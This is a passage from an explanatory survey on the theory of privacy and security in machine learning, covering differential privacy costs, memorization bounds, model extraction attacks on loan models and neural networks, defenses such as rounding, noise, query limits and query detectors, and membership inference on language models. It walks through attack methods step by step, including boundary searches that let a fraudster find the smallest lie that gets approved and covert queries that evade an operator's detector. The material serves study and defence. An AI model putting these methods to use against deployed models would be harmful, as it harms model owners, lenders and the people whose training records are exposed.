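More data reduces the loss because fewer subgroups appear only once. For ten classes, 5,000 subgroups and an ε of about 1.8, Feldman calculated a minimum loss of about 3.5 percentage points with 10,000 examples and 1.5 with 50,000. If these two sets of examples came from two groups of people in one dataset, the smaller group would lose more than twice as much accuracy. Experiments on private training have found similar differences.

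### An error in the original theorem

Assylbekov and Takhanov (2026) showed in *Posterior Frequencies and the Cost of Not Fitting* that Feldman's main theorem is false as stated. The theorem bases the cost of failing to fit an example only on how many times that example appears, but the counts of the other examples also carry information about how common it is. In their simplest counterexample, with three types and three observations, the theorem gives a cost of 0.3317, but the correct value is 0.3302.

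The discrepancy can be far larger. With 32 observations and a different set of frequencies, the loss claimed by the theorem is about 1,235 times too high. However, Assylbekov and Takhanov constructed these cases to produce the discrepancy. The learner makes mistakes only on an unusual kind of sample, which becomes rarer as the sample size grows, and both the claimed and the true loss shrink towards zero.

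In their corrected version, the error added by not fitting an example is the example's expected frequency given the whole sample. They leave open whether Feldman's conclusions about Zipf and other long-tailed distributions hold for every learner, but they prove that Feldman's value for the added error is correct on average when all single cases are weighted equally. This is enough to support the estimate for a learner that guesses on all single cases, because its error rate on them doesn't depend on the rest of the sample. The result also covers a DP learner when the labels are random and unrelated, because DP imposes the same minimum error rate on each single case. The hospital calculation doesn't rely on the theorem, because it only adds up expected errors.

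### When a model must retain irrelevant details

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, proved that for some tasks, a nearly optimal model trained on *n* examples of *d* bits each must retain a constant fraction of all *nd* bits, including many that have no bearing on the task. That fraction excludes anything the model learned about the world in general, and the result holds for any training method and any type of model. If such a task involved medical records, the model would have to memorise something close to patients' whole files, which is much more intrusive than memorising only which treatment each patient needed.

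In one task, the learner has to recognise which cluster an example belongs to. Each cluster fixes the values of a few bits, and the rest are random. A learner that has seen only one member of a cluster can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep nearly all the bits to recognise the next member. The other task is a simplified form of text prediction. Each source has a hidden string of random bits, and the learner sees the beginning of it, possibly with errors. It may later have to predict the next bit at any point in the string, so it needs to retain the whole passage it saw.

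A larger ε doesn't help much here. At ε = 8, and ignoring δ, a private model can retain at most about two dozen bits per example on average under the formula that Brown and colleagues use. That would be plenty for a yes-or-no label, but far too little if an example has thousands of bits and the task requires a fixed fraction of them.

The tasks are artificial because their clusters are unrelated to one another, whereas real sentences and images share a great deal of structure. Brown and colleagues call this a significant simplification, though they expect weaker results to hold without it. They also match the number of clusters to the size of the dataset. When there are as many examples as clusters, and the clusters are equally common, about 37% of the examples are the only ones from their cluster. With enough additional data, no example would be alone in its cluster. The theorem is also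 about what the weights contain, and an attacker may not be able to extract that efficiently. In their experiments on small models trained on synthetic clusters, however, simple attacks that only queried the models recovered an average of over 97% of the bits of examples that were alone in their cluster.

*Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) shows how quickly the memorization requirement falls as the learner sees more examples of the same cluster. With *n* examples, the requirement is at least about *d*/*n* bits for clusters shaped like bell curves in *d* dimensions, and about *d*/4<sup>*n*</sup> bits for the clusters of Brown and colleagues. Going from one example to five therefore lowers the minimum about fivefold for the bell curves and 256-fold for the other clusters, so the original theorem describes an extreme case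 even among artificial tasks.

### What privacy costs in convex learning

Privacy can reduce accuracy even when the data contains no rare subgroups, because the noise disturbs every parameter. The theory is most complete for convex problems, in which the loss forms a single bowl with no separate dips to get stuck in. Logistic regression is an example. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that with *p* parameters and *n* examples, the extra loss per training example is about

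√p / (εn).

This rate omits constants and logarithmic factors. It applies when each example has a limited effect on the loss and the parameters stay within a bounded region, with units chosen so that the worst possible extra loss is 1. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta gave an algorithm that achieves this rate and proved that no private algorithm can beat it in the worst case.

The square root appears because independent noise added to all *p* parameters has a total length proportional to √p. The loss falls as *n* grows because the noise only has to hide one example, which is also why larger groups help in DP-SGD.

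Even without privacy, a model has some extra loss on new data because its training set is only a sample. In the general case, this extra loss is about 1/√n. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) proves that the best private learner's extra loss is of the same order as the larger of this term and the privacy term. The table gives both terms for a model with 10,000 parameters and ε = 1.

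| Training examples | Loss from privacy | Loss from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Ten times as much data reduces the loss from privacy tenfold, but the loss from sampling only about threefold. Once *n* exceeds p/ε², the loss from sampling is larger and privacy adds little to the total loss. Here that happens at 10,000 examples, but with ε = 0.1 it would take a million. Privacy need not require much extra computation either, since *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives algorithms that achieve the optimal loss in time proportional to the number of examples.

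### Simple rules that no private learner can learn

For some simple rules, no amount of data is enough for a DP learner to be accurate. A threshold rule labels every number above some cut-off "yes". An ordinary learner can place the cut-off at the lowest training example labelled yes, and with about 30 examples it has a 95% chance of getting at most 10% of future cases wrong. But this cut-off reveals one person's exact value. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that when the numbers come from an infinite domain, no DP learner with a suitably small δ can learn thresholds accurately.

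The same paper shows that a class of rules is privately learnable only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. The dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing questions one at a time. For thresholds, the adversary keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range, which can go on forever in an infinite domain but only 64 times for 64-bit numbers. Computers store numbers with finite precision, so the impossibility result doesn't strictly apply to real data, and the practical question is how many more examples privacy requires.

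Two results from late 2026 nearly settle how many examples private learning needs in the worst case. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) proves that any class with Littlestone dimension *L* can be learned privately from about L log L examples, where the best earlier limit was about L<sup>5</sup>. *Refuting the Log-Star Conjecture for Private Learning* (2026) constructs classes that need about L log L examples when δ is small enough. A non-private learner can learn these classes from a number of examples that doesn't grow with *L*, so there is no general limit on how many times more data a private learner might need.

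### How far the theorems apply to large models

The assumption of a long tail is realistic for large models. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu point out that a language model is a classifier that predicts the next token, and that similar contexts form clusters, many with few examples. The theory also has some experimental support. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that an image model trained on a long-tailed dataset with memorisation suppressed failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while results for larger classes were mixed. Still, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how far the theorems extend to typical datasets.

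More data may not remove the tail. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), a theoretical study of small networks, defines tail examples by how atypical they are. A strangely written 3 in a dataset of ordinary 3s would be one. A network has to memorise the peculiarities of such an example to recognise it, so its accuracy on these examples is especially sensitive to private training. If each example is atypical in a different way, collecting more of them won't give the network a shared pattern to learn.

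The assumption that labels are unrelated is less realistic. Memorising an example only helps if the model couldn't have predicted its label from the other training data, and a large model can often infer the label from similar cases. Pretraining on public data makes this more likely. If the hospital's model had already learned the treatments for uncommon conditions from public textbooks, it would have little need to memorise the patients who had them. Pretraining doesn't reduce the need to memorise facts found only in the private records.

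Public data may make private training easier in another way. Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?*, suggest that training a neural network involves finding a good region of the loss surface and then descending within it. Noisy private updates make the region hard to find, but pretraining on public data can find it first. The researchers constructed problems where private training provably does better with public pretraining than without it, and their experiments on images and speech supported the explanation.

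The convex rate is misleading when applied directly to large models, because neural networks aren't convex. For a billion parameters, 50,000 examples and ε = 2, the formula gives an extra loss of 0.32, where 1 is the worst possible, but in practice private fine-tuning can come close to ordinary fine-tuning. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (2022) offers a possible explanation: during fine-tuning, the gradients of a pretrained language model lie mostly in a few directions. If only 100 directions mattered, the same formula would give 0.0001. The paper proves rates that don't depend on the number of parameters, but only for convex problems that meet similar conditions.

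*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) proves that privacy can reduce accuracy by a negligible amount even when a model has more parameters than examples. The result applies to sufficiently large random-feature models, which are simple networks that train only their last layer. In the range studied, additional examples barely improve a model trained without privacy, so private training can use them to compensate for the noise it adds. The proof doesn't cover networks that train all their layers.

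Theory about language generation is newer and more abstract. *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (Mehrotra, 2026) treats a language as a set of valid strings. The learner sees examples from an unknown language in a known collection and must eventually produce new valid strings. Mehrotra proves that a private learner can do this for any countable collection, but for some collections of *k* languages it needs at least on the order of k/ε examples, where an ordinary learner needs one. Identifying which language the examples come from is harder, and privacy can make it impossible even when an ordinary learner could do it.

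## The theory of how many queries reveal a model's decision logic

Differential privacy doesn't stop an attacker from copying a model, so protecting decision logic needs a separate theory. The main question is how many answers an attacker needs to build a copy that makes the same decisions as the original. Three answers can be enough if the model is small and returns exact scores.

### Three queries for a loan model

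Suppose a bank uses logistic regression to decide on loans from two inputs, an applicant's income x and existing debt y, both in thousands of pounds. The model calculates a weighted sum,

z = 0.1x − 0.2y − 2,

and converts it into a probability of repayment, p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>). The bank approves the loan if p is at least 0.5, which happens when z is at least 0. An applicant therefore needs an income of £20,000 plus twice their debt, and that line is the decision boundary.

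An attacker knows the type of model but not its three parameters, a, b and c. The attacker can convert each exact probability p into z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which gives a linear equation in a, b and c.

| Income | Debt | Probability returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 | £0 | 0.731059 | 1 | 30a + c = 1 |
| £40,000 | £0 | 0.880797 | 2 | 40a + c = 2 |
| £30,000 | £10,000 | 0.268941 | −1 | 30a + 10b + c = −1 |

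Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = 0.1, and subtracting the first from the third gives b = −0.2. So c = −2, and the attacker has the whole model. Any three applicants would work, as long as their points don't lie on one straight line when plotted by income and debt.

Larger models of this type are nearly as easy to copy. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy their logistic regressions, and 113 for the largest. The number of queries doesn't depend on how much data the owner used for training, so a bank gets no extra protection from having spent years collecting repayment records. The attacker can also choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch.

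### Finding the boundary from labels alone

Now suppose the bank returns only "approve" or "refuse". It refuses a debt-free applicant with no income and approves one with £100,000, so the boundary lies between those incomes. The attacker tries £50,000 (approved), £25,000 (approved) and £12,500 (refused), each time keeping the half of the interval in which the answer changes. After 20 queries, the interval is about a millionth of its original width, or 10 pence.

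A second search, among applicants with £10,000 of debt, finds another boundary point at £40,000. Two points determine a straight line, so about 40 queries reveal every decision the model will make. These queries don't reveal its probabilities, because multiplying a, b and c by ten would move the probabilities closer to 0 or 1 without changing any decision.

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) developed this approach for linear classifiers such as spam filters. With *d* inputs, the attacker needs *d* boundary points, or roughly 20*d* queries at this precision. When Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack on their own models, it took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations took. They also tried repeatedly retraining a copy on the inputs it classified with the least confidence. After an average of 827 queries, the copy matched the original on over 99% of tested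 inputs.

Lowd and Meek's attacker wants only the smallest change that gets a message past the filter, not the whole boundary. In the loan example, a debt-free applicant who is willing to lie needs only the first search, which shows that claiming £20,000 is enough. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues extended this result in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* to classifiers with curved boundaries, as long as one of the two classes forms a region without dents or holes. Their attacker finds a nearly optimal evasion without reconstructing the boundary. A query limit that stops attackers from copying the model could therefore still allow fraud.

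### What rounding changes

If the bank rounds its probabilities to two decimals, the three applicants in the table receive 0.73, 0.88 and 0.27. Solving the same equations with these values gives a = 0.0998, b = −0.1989 and c = −1.9988. The copy requires an income of £20,032 from a debt-free applicant instead of £20,000, so among debt-free applicants it makes the wrong decision only for those with incomes between these two figures. Extreme cases are less useful to the attacker, because a rounded score of 1.00 could correspond to any z above about 5.3.

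The attacker can also remove the rounding error. The displayed score changes from 0.73 to 0.74 where the true probability is 0.735, and the attacker can find an applicant at that point by halving an interval 20 times. Repeating the search at three different scores takes about 60 queries and lets the attacker recover all three numbers. In this example, rounding means that copying the model takes about 20 times as many queries, but the rounded scores still reveal the probabilities that labels alone would hide.

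In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on classifiers with more than two classes, rounding the class probabilities to four or five decimals had no effect on equation-solving attacks. Rounding to two or three decimals made the copied models less accurate, but they were still much better than copies made from labels alone with the same number of queries.

### Recovering networks built from linear pieces

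A neural network's outputs also give equations in its weights, but these are nonlinear and usually can't be solved directly. Attackers can instead search for weights that fit the outputs. For a small network with 2,225 parameters, Tramèr and colleagues used five queries per parameter and got a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs.

For some networks, an attacker can do better by looking for bends in the output. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs (rectified linear units), which calculate a weighted sum and output it if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs is piecewise linear, so its output changes at a constant rate as the input moves, until a neuron switches on or off and the rate changes.

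Suppose a neuron in a larger loan network calculates u = 2x − 3y − 4, where x is income and y is debt, both in thousands of pounds. The network multiplies the neuron's output by 5 before adding it to the score. While the neuron is off, it contributes nothing. Once it switches on, every extra £1,000 of income adds 10 to the score and every extra £1,000 of debt subtracts 15. An attacker who sees exact scores can find the bend where the neuron switches on and measure both changes. The ratio of these changes gives the ratio of the neuron's weights, 2 to −3, and the position of the bend gives the constant. The overall scale doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate for it.

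The bend alone doesn't show on which side the neuron is active. A neuron that calculated −u would produce the same bend, and the two outputs differ only by a straight line, which other parts of the network could supply. The attacker has to determine the active side separately for each neuron. After recovering the first layer, the attacker can calculate its effect, remove it and attack the second layer in the same way.

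Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, used this method to copy a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters. The extraction took roughly three million queries and less than an hour, and the copy's output never differed from the original's by more than about 3 parts in 100 million. They compare the problem to breaking a cipher when the attacker can choose the messages. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that resist such attacks, and nobody designs neural networks to resist them.

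The attack assumes that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, can submit any numbers as input (including ones that no real image would contain) and sees unrounded outputs. In general, it also had to try every combination of active sides, which double in number with each neuron. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) removed the need to try them all. Its attack runs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size, which is usually far more manageable than doubling with each neuron.

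### Exact recovery from labels

An attacker who sees only labels can't observe bends in the score, but the decision boundary bends too. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, exploit this as follows:

1. Find a point on the boundary by halving, as in the loan example.
2. Move along the boundary in a straight line until it bends, which shows that some neuron has switched.
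3. Measure the angle of the boundary on each side of the bend. The two flat pieces meet along an edge, and the neuron's switching surface must contain that edge.
4. Find other bends caused by the same neuron and combine their edges to determine the surface, and so the weights up to scale.
5. Walk away from the bend on both sides and note how soon the boundary bends again. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the neuron is active, so a majority vote over many bends shows which side that is.

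They demonstrated the method on an image classifier with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers. The best earlier label-based attack would have taken about 2<sup>256</sup> steps on this network and had been tested only on networks with at most four neurons.

However, the researchers took some shortcuts in the demonstration. When attacking each layer, they assumed they had recovered the earlier ones perfectly. They calculated the boundary's angles from the network's real weights, which is faster than measuring them through queries. They also didn't count the time to work out which bends belong to the same neuron, which would have taken weeks with the simplest method. With these shortcuts, the attack took about 25 hours on a 256-core machine.

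Researchers also dispute whether the attack runs in polynomial time. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) trained 20-layer networks and found neurons in the deeper layers that almost never switch off. The attacker must see a neuron switch to recover it, and the number of queries this takes grows exponentially with depth. Ignoring such a neuron doesn't work either, because it affects every later layer.

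Exact recovery may take exponential time in deep networks, but this gives a defender little protection, because a fraudster or competitor would be satisfied with a copy that nearly always gives the same answers. Ito and colleagues also propose a way to make such a copy, using the next layer to infer the combined effect of neurons that are nearly always on. The copy may have different weights, but its answers match the original's as long as those neurons stay on.

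The attacks improved further in 2026. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) speeds up the slow sorting of bends by several orders of magnitude, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) presents a complete attack that uses only labels. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) describes an attack that defeats one of the defences that train networks to resist recovery.

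### The distance to language models

Even a small modern language model has about a billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the image classifier, and the largest have a trillion or more. The 2020 attack used about 30 queries per parameter on the digit network. At that rate, extracting a billion parameters would take about 30 billion queries.

Language models are hard to extract for reasons besides size. The attacks rely on changing an input by tiny amounts, but a language model's API accepts text, which comes in discrete tokens. Language models also have smooth components, so they are not piecewise linear, and many services return randomly sampled text instead of scores. The smooth components may not protect them for long, though. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper on extracting networks with non-linear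 activations, and addresses attackers who don't know the network's architecture. So far, researchers have recovered exact weights from a commercial language model only for a single layer.

But a competitor rarely needs the exact weights. Distillation only requires a student model that behaves similarly, and learning theory describes how many examples that takes.

### Copying as a form of active learning

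In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labeled so that it can learn from fewer of them. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, point out that an attacker does the same, with the victim's model providing the labels. Any active-learning algorithm that can invent its own examples can therefore be used as an extraction attack with the same number of queries, so advances in active learning also improve extraction attacks.

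An attacker who can choose the queries needs far fewer of them. For example, an attacker might want to find the bank's income threshold for debt-free applicants to within £100, when incomes range up to £100,000. Observing only the decisions on random applicants would require on the order of 1,000 of them, while choosing each query to halve the remaining range takes ten queries. For a precision of £1, the figures are about 100,000 and 17. In general, the number of random examples grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε here is the error the attacker will accept, while the number of chosen queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε.

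The connection between model extraction and active learning also gives a reason to doubt some reported attacks. If someone could copy a complex model with a few thousand queries and no other resources, active learning could train such a model from a few thousand labels. Published active learning results fall short of that. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) concludes that the attackers' success in these experiments comes mostly from data they already had. A low query count may therefore reflect the attacker's own resources more than how much the victim model's answers revealed.

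### Why random noise adds little protection

An operator could deliberately give some wrong answers. Suppose the bank reverses 10% of its decisions at random. The attacker can send each query nine times and take the majority answer, which is wrong less than once in 1,000 cases. Extracting the loan model then takes 360 queries instead of 40, and the attacker has about a 96% chance of getting all 40 answers right.

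Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an attack needs *q* queries without noise, and the operator gives a wrong answer with probability at most ρ, where ρ is below one half, then an attacker can succeed with

8 / (1 − 2ρ)<sup>2</sup> × q × ln(q/δ)

queries. Here δ controls the attacker's risk of failure and has nothing to do with the δ of differential privacy. The additional factor grows only with the logarithm of *q*, so noise doesn't turn an easy model into a hard one. It also depends on how close ρ is to one half. Raising ρ from 10% to 40% increases the formula's result 16-fold.

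This is an upper limit, and better attacks need far fewer queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues copied a linear classifier with 64 inputs from 900 noiseless labels. With 40% of the labels reversed, a method designed for noisy answers needed 36,546 labels, which raised the cost from $0.09 to $3.65 at Amazon's price at the time. Reversing labels would harm honest customers much more than attackers, because customers normally ask once and would get a wrong answer 40% of the time.

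The proof assumes that the noise is different each time a query is repeated. An operator can defeat simple repetition by always giving the same answer to the same query, but the attacker can then ask about applicants who differ by a few pounds and combine the answers.

Randomising only the answers near the decision boundary is more promising, because attacks that search for the boundary rely on them. The proof no longer applies if some answers are wrong at least half the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues examined a defence that draws a slightly different linear classifier for every query. The best active-learning attacks failed against it, but an ordinary learning algorithm that didn't concentrate its queries near the boundary still copied the model. The researchers conclude that preventing extraction may require sacrificing accuracy.

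Answers accurate enough to be useful to customers are also good training data for an attacker. An attacker with unlimited computing power can learn a model from random examples if the model belongs to a class of limited complexity, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to that complexity. Adding noise to the answers or rounding them raises this number, but only limits on computation could block the attack completely.

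### Limits on detecting suspicious queries

An operator can leave the model's answers unchanged and watch for users whose queries look like an attack. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, studies detectors that analyse the distribution of a user's queries. A good detector should be complete, meaning it lets honest users query freely, and sound, meaning it stops attackers before they can copy the model.

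A detector with both properties can give provable security for some models. If it blocks everyone whose queries don't resemble random draws from honest traffic, an attacker who avoids detection learns no more than they would from random examples. No efficient attacker can then copy a kind of model that is computationally infeasible to learn from random examples.

Queries can look random without being random. *Covert Learning* (Canetti and Karchmer, 2021) studies how a learner can discover a function through an untrusted intermediary that sees every query and answer, without the intermediary learning anything about the function. The paper's motivating example is a laboratory that outsources its experiments, but the same technique lets an attacker hide from a model's operator.

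The disguise relies on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret set of positions in a string of bits and publishes many random strings. Each string has a label for whether the number of ones in the secret positions is odd or even, but some of the labels are wrong. Cryptographers believe that no efficient program can work out the secret positions, or even distinguish the labels from coin tosses. An attacker can use this to construct queries that look random to everyone else but have a hidden structure that the attacker uses to decode the answers. Reliably detecting these queries would require solving the parity problem.

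Karchmer uses this to prove that, for models that a reasonably small decision tree can represent, no efficient detector can be both complete in a basic sense and sound. The proof assumes a strong form of the conjecture that the parity problem is hard.

Detection may still be useful in practice. The theorem proves that some attack can evade the detector, but the attackers a bank faces may not use it. The disguised queries also imitate random strings of bits, whereas real loan applications have patterns, such as a link between income and debt, that an attacker might not know how to reproduce.

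Attackers don't need the disguise for simple models. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that covert learning in Canetti and Karchmer's sense is meaningful only for problems where learning from random examples is computationally hard. The loan model is easy to learn from random examples, so an attacker can just send realistic applications. But the attacker then gives up the advantage of choosing queries. In the earlier example, finding the threshold to within £1 would take about 100,000 realistic applications instead of 17 chosen ones.

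Detectors can also flag honest users. The later queries in a boundary search are nearly identical, so an operator could store recent queries and flag close matches, but an applicant who corrects a typing error would also produce a close match. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda et al.) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a system can detect at a given rate of false alarms. The analysis covers attacks that try to evade a classifier, but attacks that copy a model by searching for its boundary produce similar query patterns.

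### What a query limit can promise

A query limit can't protect the loan model if the bank returns exact scores. Even if each person were limited to one query, three customers could work out the whole model by comparing their results. If the bank returned only labels, the attack would take about 40 well-chosen queries, which is still a small number.

For larger models, we can calculate a minimum number of queries. An answer with ten possible labels carries at most about 3.3 bits of information. If the image classifier's 935,370 parameters could take any values, recovering them to 18 bits each would therefore require at least five million queries. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day per account, this would take one account 14 years, but 5,000 accounts could do it in a day. The limit works only if the operator can prevent people from opening many accounts or recognise which accounts belong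 together.

The minimum also applies only to someone who wants all the parameters. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy of a face-recognition model that had 412,160 parameters and returned detailed scores. That is one query for every ten parameters. From the copy, they reconstructed recognisable faces of all 40 people in the training data, using about a twentieth of the queries they estimated they would need to reconstruct the faces directly through the API.

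A limit on the number of requests protects a model less when its answers are longer. If a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, a 500-token reply could carry up to about 8,300 bits. Real text is predictable and carries much less, but still far more than a class label, so limiting total tokens restricts copying more directly than limiting requests.

In theory, a query limit mainly makes copying more expensive. It can deter a competitor if collecting the answers would cost more than training a similar model independently. It prevents copying when an attacker can't collect enough answers across all accounts to build the copy. This is most plausible when the model is complex, its answers are brief and the attacker has little relevant data or no suitable pretrained model to start from.

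Query limits also protect better against attackers who need an exact copy. Suppose the bank's model used 200 yes-or-no questions and treated one secret combination of answers as an exception. Finding that combination by trial and error could take up to 2<sup>200</sup> queries, so even a generous limit would protect it. But a copy that missed the exception would be right about practically every real applicant, which is all a competing lender would want.

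## Experiments on how much undefended models reveal about their training data

Differential privacy limits what any attacker could learn about training records, but an operator can't use it to determine how much an undefended model reveals. Researchers measure this mainly with membership inference, and the results depend heavily on the stage of training. Attacks on the general text used to pretrain language models often do little better than chance, but attacks on the smaller datasets used to fine-tune them sometimes identify most of the records.

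### How a membership experiment works

Researchers train a model on a randomly chosen half of a dataset's records. They then show the attacker records from both halves, and the attacker tries to identify the ones the model trained on (the members). Because the selection was random, the two halves don't differ systematically, so any success beyond chance must come from information the model reveals.

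Carlini and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 small photographs and tested the simplest attack on it, which labels a record as training data if its loss is below a cut-off. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But among the 1% of photographs with the lowest losses, where the attack should have been most reliable, only 48% were in the training data, because an easy photograph has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

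Their own attack, LiRA (the likelihood ratio attack), allows for the difficulty of each record:

1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that half of them include the target record.
2. Measure each reference model's confidence in the right answer for that record, on a scale where the values roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the models that trained on the record and another to the models that didn't.
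4. Query the real model, and calculate how many times more likely its confidence is under the first curve than under the second.

Suppose confidence in one photograph averages 6 among models trained on it and 4 among models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group. If the real model's confidence is 7, that value is about 55 times more likely if the photograph was in its training data. For an easier photograph that averages 7.1 with training and 7.0 without, a confidence of 7 is almost no evidence.

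The table compares LiRA with two earlier attacks on the photograph classifier.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off for every record's loss | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Confident guesses about unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The second attack has the lowest average accuracy because it makes no confident guesses about most images, but for the few images it singles out, it is far more dangerous than the first. Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example of two attacks that are both right 50.05% of the time. One identifies one person in a thousand with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, while the other does barely better than chance for everyone.

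Many studies of language models instead report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC has the same weakness as average accuracy, because it averages over all false positive rates, including those too high to be useful to an attacker.

### Pretraining data and the flaw in early tests

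In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. The AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except code from GitHub, where it reached 0.717. Across the whole training collection, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.558.

They suggest two main reasons. The first is that the models trained on a vast amount of text for only about one epoch (one pass through the data), so each passage had little influence. The second is that text outside the training set overlaps with text inside it. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in Wikipedia passages outside the training set also appeared in the training data.

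Other researchers had reported much better results, but many of their tests were flawed. The popular WikiMIA test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. An attack can do well on this test by recognising recent topics, even if it learns nothing from the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) showed that methods that didn't use a model's outputs at all could beat the published attacks, including on datasets whose creators had tried to remove such differences between members and non-members. On WikiMIA, a classifier using only word counts identified 94.7% of members at a 5% false positive rate.

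Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, avoided the problem by using models whose developers had published the order of the training data and copies of the model saved during training. They took a copy saved partway through the first epoch and counted text the model had already seen as members and text still to come as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data beforehand, the two sets had no systematic difference, and classifiers given only the text did no better than chance.

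Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters then had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, none significantly better than guessing. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the test could have missed a slight effect, such as a true AUC of 0.52, but not the high AUCs reported in earlier papers.

Removing duplicates can also bias a test. Duan and colleagues removed non-members that overlapped with the training data, which made the remaining non-members unusual. According to Wang and colleagues, other researchers found that a word-counting classifier could reach an AUC of 0.86 on some of the resulting datasets.

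### Stronger attacks on pretraining data

These attacks may have failed because pretrained models leak little, or only because the attacks were weak. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained over 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models in each of their main attacks.

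When the models trained for one epoch on an amount of text suited to their size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. This shows that pretraining does leak membership, and that attacks that use less compute had missed some of the leakage. But LiRA was still often wrong, and more reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

Even LiRA's most confident guesses were unreliable. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores for one model, 713 were in the training data, compared with about 500 expected by chance. None of the 713 was practical to extract. Even for the easiest one, an attacker who had the first 50 tokens would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of getting the next 50. Membership inference and extraction therefore seem to detect different forms of memorisation, and a low AUC doesn't rule out the recitation that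 people have observed in commercial products.

The largest model in these experiments was far smaller than today's leading models, so the results may not apply to them. Running the same attack on a leading commercial model would require pretraining many similar models, which is far too expensive for an ordinary attacker.

An attacker with the model's weights can also train the model further. In *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for completing candidate texts correctly, on the theory that it would more easily relearn texts it had already seen. On a test that pairs older and newer versions of the same Wikipedia articles, their attack had an AUC of 0.606, compared with 0.506 for the best standard loss-based attack. It reached 0.924 on scientific papers, but the papers in the training data were older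 than those outside it, so the difference in dates may explain part of that score.

A whole book or dataset is easier to detect than a single passage because weak evidence adds up. If an attack has an AUC of 0.55 on single paragraphs, averaging its scores over 100 paragraphs could raise the AUC to about 0.90, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. Paragraphs from one book resemble each other, so the real gain would be smaller. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, combined paragraph scores and succeeded in detecting documents and datasets on both pretrained and fine-tuned models. A model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can also reveal a dataset. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, found traces of whole datasets in the rare tokens of the tokenizer's vocabulary. These methods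 help a publisher with a large archive more than someone looking for one person's record.

### Why fine-tuning reveals more

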